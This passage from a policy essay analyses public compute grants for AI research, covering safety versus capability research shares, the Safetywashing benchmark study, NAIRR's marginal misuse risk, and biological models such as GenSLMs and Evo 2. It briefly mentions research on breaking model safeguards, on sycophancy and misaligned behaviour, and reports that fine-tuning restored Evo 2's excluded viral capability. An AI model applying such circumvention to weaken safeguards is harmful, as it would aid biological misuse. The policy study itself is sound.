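The s1 researchers published the model, data and code, which helped critics like Wu examine the method. Companies at the frontier had little reason to adopt it, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a reasoning model, R1, that scored 79.8% on the same competition. The main effect of s1 was probably to show people with small budgets how cheaply they could make their own reasoning model, which matters more for the spread of capability than for the frontier.

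### Would more compute have produced more of this?

| | Experiment | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Six GPT-2 training runs, comparing three programs at two sizes | 3,600 |
| DPO | One pass through the dialogue data | 2 (estimate) |
| s1 | Final fine-tuning run | 7 |

These figures leave out pilot studies and failures, so the true totals are higher, but none of the three needed a national supercomputer. The GPT-2 runs would have taken nearly four months on four A100s, which is what academics typically have. The s1 run was short but needed many chips at once, because fine-tuning all of a 32-billion-parameter model by the usual method takes about 500 gigabytes of memory.

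More compute would probably have produced more such results, but far fewer than in proportion to the compute added. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over training on the 1,000 they chose. DPO came from algebra, and FlashAttention from unusual skill in programming GPUs. Spare chips do make it easier to try ideas that may fail, though, and researchers don't publish lists of the ideas they never tried.

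Others might have found the same methods a little later. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, had already published a way to save memory in attention, and Dao and colleagues started from code that Nvidia had released. Three famous successes picked from tens of thousands of papers are also weak evidence of what an average grant produces.

These results took so little compute that restricting academics' access to chips may not prevent similar capability work. A limit of 10,000 H100-hours per project would have allowed all the experiments in the table but blocked Gemma Scope, which took about 45,000. Some safety research needs far more compute than some of the most useful capability research, so a uniform limit could easily harm safety research more than capability research.

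### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A programme could instead favour safety projects, if it could recognise them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. The Center for AI Safety provided compute for the work.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the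 reverse order. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising models on questions too hard for most people | GPQA | 0.78 |
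| Freedom from stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The average correlation between capability tests was 0.68, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as close to general capability as one capability test usually is to another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were similarly close to general capability. A company could improve its score on these benchmarks just by training a larger model and then present that model as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please funders, which is a danger for any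 programme that reserves compute for safety.

By this test, the evidence for DPO shows capability, since Rafailov and colleagues mainly measured whether judges preferred the replies of models trained with it. The negative correlations are more useful to a funder because they mark problems that seem to get worse as models improve, which companies will therefore not solve just by improving their models.

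One weakness of the method is that a correlation across models does not show that a particular technique improves capability. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA, but a technique that makes one fixed model more truthful might not change its mathematical ability. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often agreed to compare techniques on a fixed model and then gradually stopped doing so. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

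A LessWrong commenter called nostalgebraist also raised a smaller objection, pointing out that one diagram relied on a measure called "slope" that the methods section never defined. The comment appeared under adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary of the work posted on the forum.

Later tests suggest that such correlations can change with the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misaligned behaviour was about −0.45 in the original set of 21 models but 0.07 among 19 added ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that, among 56 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, but safety benchmarks do not. The safety rankings may be inconsistent because words like "safety" and "fairness" each cover several properties. A correlation from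 2024 is therefore a reason for a funder to ask questions about a project, but not enough on its own to reject it.

### How much AI research is about safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the newest estimate of safety's share of research. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from its title and abstract. Safety papers made up 8.3% of the total in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019.

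Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them on AI ethics, and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers. ETO, a Georgetown University project, had earlier estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that safety made up 2% of all AI research. However, ETO counted a much wider range of publications and included topics such as algorithmic fairness.

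Silva's definition covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. It excludes discrimination, privacy and similar harms, which Silva counts as ethics. Silva argues that this definition, which AI companies also use, leaves out harm to Black people. Ethics papers made up another 6.0% in 2025, bringing the two categories together to 12.4%.

Over the six years, 35% of safety papers were on interpretability, 19% on breaking models' safeguards and 18% on alignment training. Controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together accounted for 28 of the 2,182 papers. Methods like DPO fit under alignment training. Excluding that category would put safety's share for 2025 at about 5.2%, assuming alignment training made up the same proportion of safety papers that year as over the whole period.

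### The one-eleventh calculation

Whether 6% or 8% is enough depends on how companies already divide their compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a leading AI company uses 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, which gives a ratio of safety to capability research of 0.1. No company has published such a breakdown.

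Suppose a government adds A units for academics, and a fraction f goes to safety and the rest to capability. The ratio rises if

(5 + fA) ÷ (50 + (1 − f)A) > 5 ÷ 50.

Multiplying out gives 50f > 5(1 − f), so f must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. This threshold is the same for a programme of any size, but the programme's size affects how far the ratio moves, as the following figures for one added unit show.

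| Share of the added unit used for safety | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|
| 6.4% (Silva, 2025) | −0.6% |
| 8.3% (Effective Altruism Forum post, 2026) | −0.2% |
| 12.4% (Silva, safety and ethics together) | +0.7% |
| 50% | +9% |
| 100% | +20% |

If academics split compute between safety and capability in the same proportions as conference papers, an unconditional grant very slightly favours capability under a narrow definition of safety and safety under a broad one. Reserving half of the compute for safety would matter far more than which paper count is right.

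The threshold depends heavily on the assumed split between safety and capability spending. If companies spent 1 unit on safety and 54 on capability, the threshold would fall to 1.8%, and even the narrow counts would pass easily. If they spent 10 and 45, it would be 18%, and all the counts would fail.

The calculation also counts all non-safety work as capability research. Much academic work, such as using existing methods to classify medical images, is neither. With 6.4% of a grant going to safety, the ratio of safety to capability research falls only if more than 64% goes to making leading models more capable. A typical university programme may well devote a smaller share to that.

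The number of papers is a poor measure of compute. Gemma Scope and s1 would each count as one paper, though Gemma Scope used thousands of times as much compute as s1's final run. If the average safety paper used half as much compute as other papers, a 6.4% share of papers would be only 3.3% of compute. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also points out that companies rarely publish work that improves their best models, so conference papers probably overstate safety's share of all AI research.

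Diminishing returns don't change the threshold if they affect safety and capability research equally. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. If the same is true of safety research, one more unit of compute speeds up safety by 9.5% and capability by 1%, because safety starts with so little, and the threshold stays at one eleventh. The threshold rises to one sixth if extra compute helps safety research half as strongly as it helps capability research, and falls to 1 in 21 if it helps twice as strongly. Nobody has measured this difference, and it could be large in either direction, since some safety problems may be limited more by a shortage of good ideas than of chips.

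The most serious omission is the spread of ideas. If a published method makes capability research 2% more efficient, companies that apply it to their 50 units gain the equivalent of one more, even if the academic who found it used almost no compute. Safety methods can also spread, if companies choose to use them. FlashAttention speeds up safety experiments like everything else, so it may leave the ratio unchanged. But more capable models would still arrive sooner, leaving less time for work that extra compute does little to speed up, such as writing laws and training auditors.

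## The US National AI Research Resource: how much risk a public allocation adds

The one-eleventh calculation compares safety research with capability research. Critics of shared compute also worry that a grant will let somebody build something dangerous they could not have built otherwise. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a good programme for estimating this danger because it supports almost every kind of AI research and publishes the names of its project leaders.

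The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and teachers in the United States computing time, data and access to commercial models. These come from public supercomputers and from companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, which began as a pilot in January 2024. By NSF's count, the programme had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026.

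### How large the grants are

In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that the pilot's first six facilities had set aside about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for AI projects, assuming every chip ran at peak speed. The machines could do that much computation in only about ten days, but they spend most of their time on other science. A single H100 at peak speed would need roughly 900,000 hours.

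The hardware has improved since. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list five public systems with 1,360 H100-class chips between them. Running all of these for a year would provide

1,360 × 8,760 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is slightly less than GPT-4 took to train. NAIRR projects get only part of that time, and they share it.

Individual grants vary widely in size. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer for the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing proteins by computer. NVIDIA has given NAIRR researchers at least four of its eight-chip machines for at least a month. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models for studying what models memorise from their training data, used 200,000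 A100-hours, so its grant was probably one of the largest.

| Grant | Chip time | H100-hours | Share of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 5,000 hours | 1,700 to 6,700 | 2% to 10% |
| Nvidia's minimum | 32 chips for a month | 7,800 | 11% |
| Hubble | 200,000 A100-hours | 67,000 | 95% |

All the conversions assume A100 chips. Baker's figure is a range because the hours could be for one chip or for a four-chip machine. The last column uses the reporting threshold for biological-sequence models in President Biden's revoked order. Hubble is a language model, so the threshold would not have applied, but a biology project with the same grant would have come very close to reaching it.

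Most grants are probably closer to the first two rows. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025), who train applicants, describe a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as excellent. That is about 17,000 H100-hours if the chips are A100s.

### Marginal risk

A grant's marginal risk is the amount by which it raises expected harm:

marginal risk = (chance of harm with the grant − chance of harm without it) × severity of the harm.

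Nobody can measure these chances directly, but we can ask who receives the compute, what else they could rent or download, and what the grant adds to that.

NAIRR's recipients must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most facilities do not require them to be citizens. They apply from an institutional email address and name everyone on the team. At least two reviewers read each full proposal, and the programme publishes the project leader's name and the size of the allocation. A criminal could rent chips with far less scrutiny. The rules would not stop a dishonest member of a respectable laboratory, though, and none of the six review criteria that Dahan and colleagues list concerns misuse. (A public cluster can also check users' identities and monitor their jobs.)

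Recipients must also make their results openly available. This is a sensible condition for publicly funded science, but it means that anyone who can download a result could misuse it. In a programme whose recipients are mostly honest academics, publication probably adds more risk than fraud does. NSF could reduce the risk from publication by letting reviewers exempt hazardous model parameters from the rule, while still requiring recipients to publish the paper.

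What people could do without the grant sets the baseline. Let B be the compute that someone already owns or could afford to rent, G the grant, and H the compute needed to build a particular hazardous model. The grant makes the difference only if

B < H ≤ B + G.

A grant matters only if a hazard needs more computing power than the person already has, but no more than they would have with the grant. Suppose a researcher can use four A100s for a month, equivalent to about 1,000 H100-hours, and has $10,000 to rent H100s at $3 an hour. Without a grant, the researcher has about 4,300 H100-hours. A grant of 1,250 raises the total to 5,550, so it matters only for hazards that need between 4,300 and 5,550. A grant as large as Hubble's raises the total to about 71,000, just enough to train a biological model at the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

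This test covers only training. A person also needs data, skill and, for a biological weapon, a laboratory. If someone has already published an equally dangerous model, H falls to the small amount needed to run or fine-tune it.

### One million H100-hours

In 2025 Voltage Park, a company that rents out chips, pledged one million H100-hours to the pilot, as NSF announced. At the speed used throughout, the gift provides

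10^6 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The donation alone was slightly larger than everything CSET had counted in the pilot a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that xAI used about 350 times as much compute as the donation to train Grok 4, its leading model of mid-2025. The donation is therefore too small to train a rival to Grok 4 by the same methods. But it is 14 times the threshold for biological-sequence models, so whether it counts as large depends on the hazard being considered.

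The gift was also meant for many projects. An equal split among 800 would give each one 1,250 H100-hours, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than 2% of the biological threshold and about 1/280,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would still be useful to a typical academic, who would need over five weeks to do the same work on four A100s.

Renting the same hours has become cheaper. In September 2026, an H100-hour cost roughly $2 to $3.50 at specialist companies and $7 to $11 at the largest cloud providers, according to *AquiLLM* (2026), an evaluation of software that answers scientists' questions.

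| | H100-hours | Specialist companies | Largest providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gift | 1,000,000 | $2 million to $3.5 million | $7 million to $11 million |
| Biological threshold | 70,000 | $140,000 to $245,000 | $490,000 to $770,000 |
| One of 800 equal shares | 1,250 | $2,500 to $4,400 | $8,750 to $13,750 |

An equal share, worth $3,000, adds very little to what a moderately funded criminal group could do. A hostile government could easily afford the whole gift. The grant adds most for someone who can train a model but has no money, and whose bad intentions colleagues and reviewers have missed. There are presumably few such people, and one share would not let them do much.

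The main reason to think that small grants do more for research than for misuse is that honest researchers often can't spend the $3,000 that would buy the same computing power, while a group planning a crime doesn't need a department's permission to spend it. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no budget for renting chips. A university that pays a student's salary may have no fund for a cloud bill, and the student is unlikely to pay it personally.

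The argument is much weaker for large grants. If NSF divided Voltage Park's gift among ten projects instead of 800, each would get 100,000 H100-hours, enough to exceed the biological threshold by a wide margin. The marginal risk would be higher even though the total was the same. Grants could become more concentrated without anyone intending it. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year while the number of new grants fell by about 20%, and they see a general shift towards fewer, larger projects. An agency that wants to limit risk should therefore pay more attention to the biggest allocations than to the size of the whole programme.

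### Access and performance effects

All of these comparisons will go out of date, because the cost of training a model to a given capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two consequences. More people can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect), and each of them can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The performance effect also helps large companies, so they can stay ahead while others reach the level those companies used to be at.

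Heim and Pilz give rates for both causes of the falling cost in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, their summary of the work. From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, every nine months. Over one year the two multiply to

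2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.4 × 2.5 ≈ 3.6.

So a dollar goes 3.6 times as far each year. This fits reasonably well with their figures for the cost of training a model to that accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of at least 3.8 a year.

The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, that each developer's spending stays constant, and that everyone has enough training data. Suppose that every year a donor gives a single project a gift with the same dollar value as Voltage Park's, and that a company spends 350 times as much. The table shows how much effective compute the project and the company can each buy, where 1 is the project's amount at the start.

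| Years from start | Donated project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 350 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 47 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 170 | 59,000 |
| 5 | 600 | 210,000 |

If models became dangerous at 350, the company would reach that level at once and the donated project after about four and a half years. By then the company would be above 120,000. The ratio between them would stay the same, but a budget of a few million dollars would now be enough to build a dangerous model.

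The same arithmetic turns a grant into time. Someone who could afford B without help, and who receives a grant G, reaches any given capability earlier by

ln(1 + G/B) ÷ ln(3.6) years.

A grant that doubles a group's compute puts it six and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise be. For the researcher with 4,300 H100-hours, an equal share of Voltage Park's gift provides a lead of two to three months, and a grant like Hubble's provides a little over two years. If costs fell tenfold each year instead, doubling a group's compute would put it less than four months ahead. Although faster progress makes the future more dangerous, each grant matters less because the recipient would soon have managed without it.

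Time is a useful measure of the risk a grant adds because defenders can use the delay between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Heim and Pilz want the leading companies to use that delay to warn governments and build defences, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do. A grant that brings a hazard forward by two years leaves two years less for this work. Heim and Pilz doubt that advanced models would help defenders as much in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

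Real developers do not fit the model's assumptions very well. Large companies have increased their spending much faster than other developers and keep some algorithms secret, which widens the gap between them. Some developers release their AI models' parameters, which narrows the gap, and a ceiling on performance would narrow it too.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to extra compute diminish so much that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best. A rough example shows how the gap can shrink even if the ratio of budgets stays the same. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of a model's avoidable prediction error, the company with 350 times the compute starts with 25% less error than the donated project. After five years both have cut their error by about 27%, so the absolute difference between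 them has also shrunk by about 27%.

The crux is whether a small difference in prediction error means a small difference in what a model can do, and Gundlach and colleagues offer benchmark data as evidence that it does. Even if they are right, the company could still run its model far more than a small group could. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends their framework to developers with equally good models but unequal budgets for running them. The richer developer can spend more computation on each task or do more tasks. The small group might therefore match the company's model at writing one piece of malicious software while the company uses thousands of copies to look for flaws. Convergence would make misuse harder to prevent, but it would give little reason to stop small grants, since cheap training would make dangerous models affordable without them.

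### Small models and free downloads

Some hazards have already spread this far, according to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that governments focus on models that need a lot of compute and overlook the growing danger from models that need little. Using scores for over 5,000 open-weight models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Training costs may not have fallen as fast, because developers can make up for a model's smaller size by training it on more text.

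Puri then estimated the computation behind several kinds of crime, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and fake images. Puri took a historical case, broke it into pieces of text, sound and image, and measured how much work it took an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, to generate each piece. Puri varied uncertain quantities such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware, and ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough even at the highest estimates.

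This is good evidence that the campaigns are cheap, but weaker evidence that they would work. Puri assumes the campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough. High benchmark scores may also come from training a model for the benchmark. But Puri cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

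A limit on the size of grants would not prevent these crimes, just as it would not prevent someone from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures and training spam filters took more computation than the simulated crimes, so a limit low enough to stop the crimes would also stop the research. But a NAIRR grant adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to commit the crimes, because B is already larger than H.

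Attackers can also skip training by downloading an open-weight model. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That figure depends on the benchmarks used, and the lag may have changed since, but it would have to be some 18 times as long to match the four and a half years that the donated project needs to catch up by training its own model. For general-purpose models, then, someone who wants a dangerous capability would normally get it sooner by waiting for an open-weight release, so the most important decision is whether a large developer publishes its model's parameters.

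Grants can still make small models more dangerous indirectly, by supporting research that improves them. NSF describes a NAIRR project in which doctoral students at the University of Utah test the accuracy and trustworthiness of compressed language models, which need less hardware than the originals. NSF hopes the work will speed up the adoption of compressed models. Testing whether compression damages a model's safeguards is valuable safety research, but criminals who want to run a model on a laptop would also benefit from knowing which compressed models work well. Since companies have strong commercial reasons to compress their own models, the students' work probably adds little danger.

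Heim and Pilz note an important exception to the claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. A specialised model for predicting how a virus interacts with its host may need little training compute, and there may be no downloadable general-purpose model that can do the same job.

### Skills and larger grants

Counting one grant at a time may understate the risk, because a subsidy also changes what people know and what they ask for next.

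Anyone with money can replace donated chips within minutes, but gaining experience takes longer. Hubble's cluster had 64 A100s, so its 200,000 GPU-hours amount to more than four months of continuous running. Anyone who keeps a job like that going learns to deal with failed chips, corrupted data and training runs that go wrong. Nvidia's engineers also helped NAIRR researchers use its machines. People keep these skills after the allocation runs out and take them to new employers or other countries.

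Most NAIRR training is more elementary. A sample course in Dahan and colleagues' slides gives each of 150 students 20 hours on half an A100, which is enough to learn to train a small model. Free tutorials teach much of the same material, and AI companies train far more people to run large clusters than NAIRR can. Safety researchers lack these same skills when they try to work on large models, so it is hard to say whether spreading them raises or lowers the risk overall. NAIRR could find out more by asking former users what they went on to do, since it already requires a final report from each project.

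The political version of the objection has better evidence. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. NSF cites demand for the pilot as a reason to build on it. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, has joined an NSF programme of regional AI centres that builds on the pilot. Each round of grants gives researchers, universities and suppliers a reason to support the next.

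The White House's AI Action Plan also backed NAIRR, and a government that wants to lead the world in AI might have extended the programme whatever its users thought. But the objection could still be right, and grants could grow. An equal share of Voltage Park's gift would have to become 56 times as large to reach the biological threshold. That is quite possible within a permanent programme, and *Hubble* had nearly that much in 2025, so the objection is serious for biological models. Matching Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost at least $700 million at current prices. Academics seem unlikely to persuade Congress to spend that on a single project, so the objection is weak for frontier models.

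NSF can also set conditions as the resource grows. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is now working out how the permanent resource will run, according to Allen and Taufer. NSF could add a question about misuse to the review of every project that trains a model on biological sequences, and of any other project above about 20,000 H100-hours. This would affect few applicants, since an equal share of the Voltage Park gift is a sixteenth of that threshold. The question would be harder to introduce once hundreds of laboratories relied on large grants without it.

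## GenSLMs and Evo 2: biological models and public supercomputers

Large public allocations of computing time are most worrying in biology, and US government laboratories have already given several to one team of biological modellers. In 2022 researchers led by Argonne National Laboratory used its Polaris supercomputer to train GenSLMs, a family of models of genes from bacteria and the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2, a much larger model that it trained on chips supplied by Nvidia.

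Models like these are dual-use. A model that helps vaccine designers anticipate how a virus will change might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

### What a genome language model learns

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a genome, much as an ordinary language model learns by predicting the next word, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the nucleotide that comes next in the genome.

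To predict well, the model has to learn patterns left by evolution. Mutations that break an essential gene are rare in living things, because organisms that carry them tend to die without offspring. A trained model therefore gives such a mutation a low probability, even without information about what the gene does. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

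A model can use the same learned patterns to write new sequences that look natural. Writing sequences that work in a living cell is much harder, and a sequence contains no direct record of how an organism behaves in a host. A model's abilities also depend heavily on which genomes its developers chose to train it on.

### GenSLMs

It can take weeks for specialists to examine the mutations in a new virus variant and for laboratories to test the ones that look worrying. In *GenSLMs*, Zvyagin, Brace and colleagues (2022) set out to flag worrying variants from the genome alone, before cases surged. They trained general models on 110 million gene sequences from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, then trained some of them further on 1.5 million coronavirus genomes. Both sets came from a public database.

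Zvyagin and colleagues' main evidence comes from a small model that sorted later variants into distinct groups, although it was trained only on genomes from the first year of the pandemic. This shows that the model had learned something general about the virus, but the test used variants that health officials had already identified. Officials also need to know whether a new variant will spread, which is harder to predict. Zvyagin and colleagues acknowledge that they had yet to compare their approach rigorously with models of proteins, or to deal with noise and bias in the data. They do not discuss misuse, and they made the models' parameters freely available.

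The work won a Gordon Bell Special Prize, an award for supercomputing research on COVID-19. In *Using Genome-Scaling Language Models to Reveal SARS-CoV-2 Evolutionary Dynamics*, Argonne National Laboratory says it hopes the work will lay the groundwork for a "pandemic observatory" that helps health officials respond quickly to new variants.

### What Polaris added

Zvyagin and colleagues report using 1.54 zettaflops. Engineers normally use that word for a speed, 10^21 operations a second, but all 2,240 of Polaris's GPUs together could manage less than a thousandth of that. The figure matches the number of operations in each training step multiplied by the numbers of steps and GPUs, so it must be a total. At the usual speed, that comes to

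(1.54 × 10^21) ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1,100 H100-hours.

This is slightly less than one equal share of the Voltage Park gift, so renting it would cost a few thousand dollars.

The actual computing time was higher. The team's chips ran at 14% of their peak speed at best, and at that rate the job would take about 3,000 H100-hours. The total also leaves out the further training on coronavirus genomes, and some of the team's runs lasted more than a week.

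However, most of the computation brought little benefit. The largest model, with 25 billion parameters, used 92% of it but predicted gene sequences less well than a model a tenth of its size, probably because the larger model needed longer training. The smaller one took only about 43 H100-hours. The model that sorted the coronavirus variants was smaller still, with 25 million parameters.

Polaris mainly added speed. The largest model trained on 1,024 GPUs in well under a day, so the team could try several sizes quickly. If a government had refused the allocation, it would have slowed the project, but a determined group with a few thousand dollars could still have done the work. A limit on the size of training runs would not have helped either. As with the crimes Puri simulated, the limit would have had to be so low that it also stopped ordinary research.

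The later allocations were far larger. In the first three months of 2024 the team used up 50,000 node-hours on Polaris, according to insideHPC's *Exascale*. A node is one machine in a cluster, and each Polaris node has four A100s, so this was 200,000 GPU-hours, as much as *Hubble* used and just under the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The director of the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then awarded the team time on Frontier, one of the world's fastest computers. The team later received 270,000 node-hours on Aurora, Argonne's newer machine, which has six GPUs per node. If each GPU were only as fast as an A100, this allocation would equal about 540,000 H100-hours, over seven times the threshold.

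The team planned to divide this computing time among many models, covering several families of viruses and later bacteria, with vaccines and new antibiotics among the intended uses. Even so, few people could afford that much compute, which would cost at least $1 million to rent. A laboratory that provides it has real influence over what the recipients build and publish, which it did not have over the original GenSLMs.

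### Evo 2

Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. NVIDIA provided 2,048 H100s through its own cloud service as part of a partnership with the institute. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 1.6 million H100-hours. Arc Institute reports that training took several months. Three months on 2,048 chips would be 4.4 million chip-hours, so either the chips ran well below 40% of their peak or the period included other runs.

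| Model | Training FLOP | H100-hours | Share of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2.1 × 10^20 | 150 | 0.2% |
| GenSLMs (all general models) | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1,100 | 1.5% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 97,000 | 140% |
| Evo 2 (largest version) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 million | 2,200% |

The figures for RFdiffusion and AlphaFold 3 come from Rivera (2025), *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Rivera uses them to argue that training compute is a poor guide to risk. RFdiffusion designs proteins that do not exist in nature, which could be more hazardous than predicting protein shapes, as AlphaFold 3 does. Yet RFdiffusion used less than a six-hundredth as much compute, and the reporting rule in President Biden's order would not have applied to it.

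Evo 2 has already been useful. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the year after the model's release, describes outside researchers using it to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Arc's own scientists used it to design viruses that attack only bacteria, which might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. People have downloaded the model's code over 88,000 times. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) confirms that the developers also published the parameters and training data, so outsiders can check the results and build on them.

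Evo 2's developers left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Arc Institute found that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses. When its testers tried to get the model to produce harmful viral proteins, the results were "effectively random". The exclusion seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Rivera reports that similar exclusions did not significantly harm the general performance of the first Evo model or of ESM3, a model of proteins. However, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2, and fine-tuning is usually cheap.

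Leaving out hazardous data is therefore worth doing, but for an open-weight model it tends to delay misuse rather than prevent it. It protects better when the developer also keeps control of the weights. No condition on public supercomputers would have affected Evo 2's release, since Nvidia supplied the chips. A government that wanted to influence the next such model would have to regulate developers directly or offer them something they want.

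### How many models have safeguards

Arc Institute did more to safeguard its model than most developers. Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI found in 2025 that fewer than 3% of over 360 biological models had any safeguard, such as filtered training data, a risk evaluation, refusals of hazardous requests or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

Many biological models pose little danger, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. A model that predicts crop yields, for example, does not need to refuse requests. The share of hazardous models that lack safeguards would be a more useful figure, but calculating it requires deciding which models are hazardous.

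RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to do this with a Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes six steps.

1. They defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design.
2. They searched for tools in those categories and found 1,131, from 76 countries.
3. They chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study.
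4. They recorded when and where developers had released the tools, and where in a chain of events leading to harm each might help.
5. They assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, and how mature and available it was.
6. They combined these assessments into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning action was recommended, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues add that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and that the index showed no correlation between how open a tool was and how useful it might be for causing harm.

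This need not conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the most capable models have more safeguards, because general capability is different from capability for harm. Developers may guard their biggest models because those attract attention or are commercially valuable, while a small specialised tool from a university laboratory is protected for neither reason.

The index is useful for deciding which tools to examine first. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous they are, because a tool may help with one step without anybody being able to complete the others. The figure of 13 in 57 also does not apply to biological tools in general, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced. The index goes out of date quickly, since most of those tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools continuously, and plans a calculator that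 developers can use to estimate the risk of their own.

### Data, laboratory skill or compute

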